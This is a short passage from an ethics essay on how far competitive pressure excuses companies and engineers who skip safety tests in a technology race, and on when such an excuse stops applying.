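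Pressure can also reduce blame. Musk's remark that competitors will crush a company that doesn't race may explain why a frightened executive gives in. A junior engineer who would lose their job by objecting has a better excuse than the executive who set the deadline. But fear of losing a business is a weak excuse for endangering lives, particularly for someone who chose to enter the race knowing what it would be like.

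An excuse also stops applying when the facts behind it change. A company that skipped three months of tests because it honestly expected a rival's launch should start running them as soon as it learns the launch isn't coming. If its own system is already in use, the company may have to withdraw it until the tests are finished.
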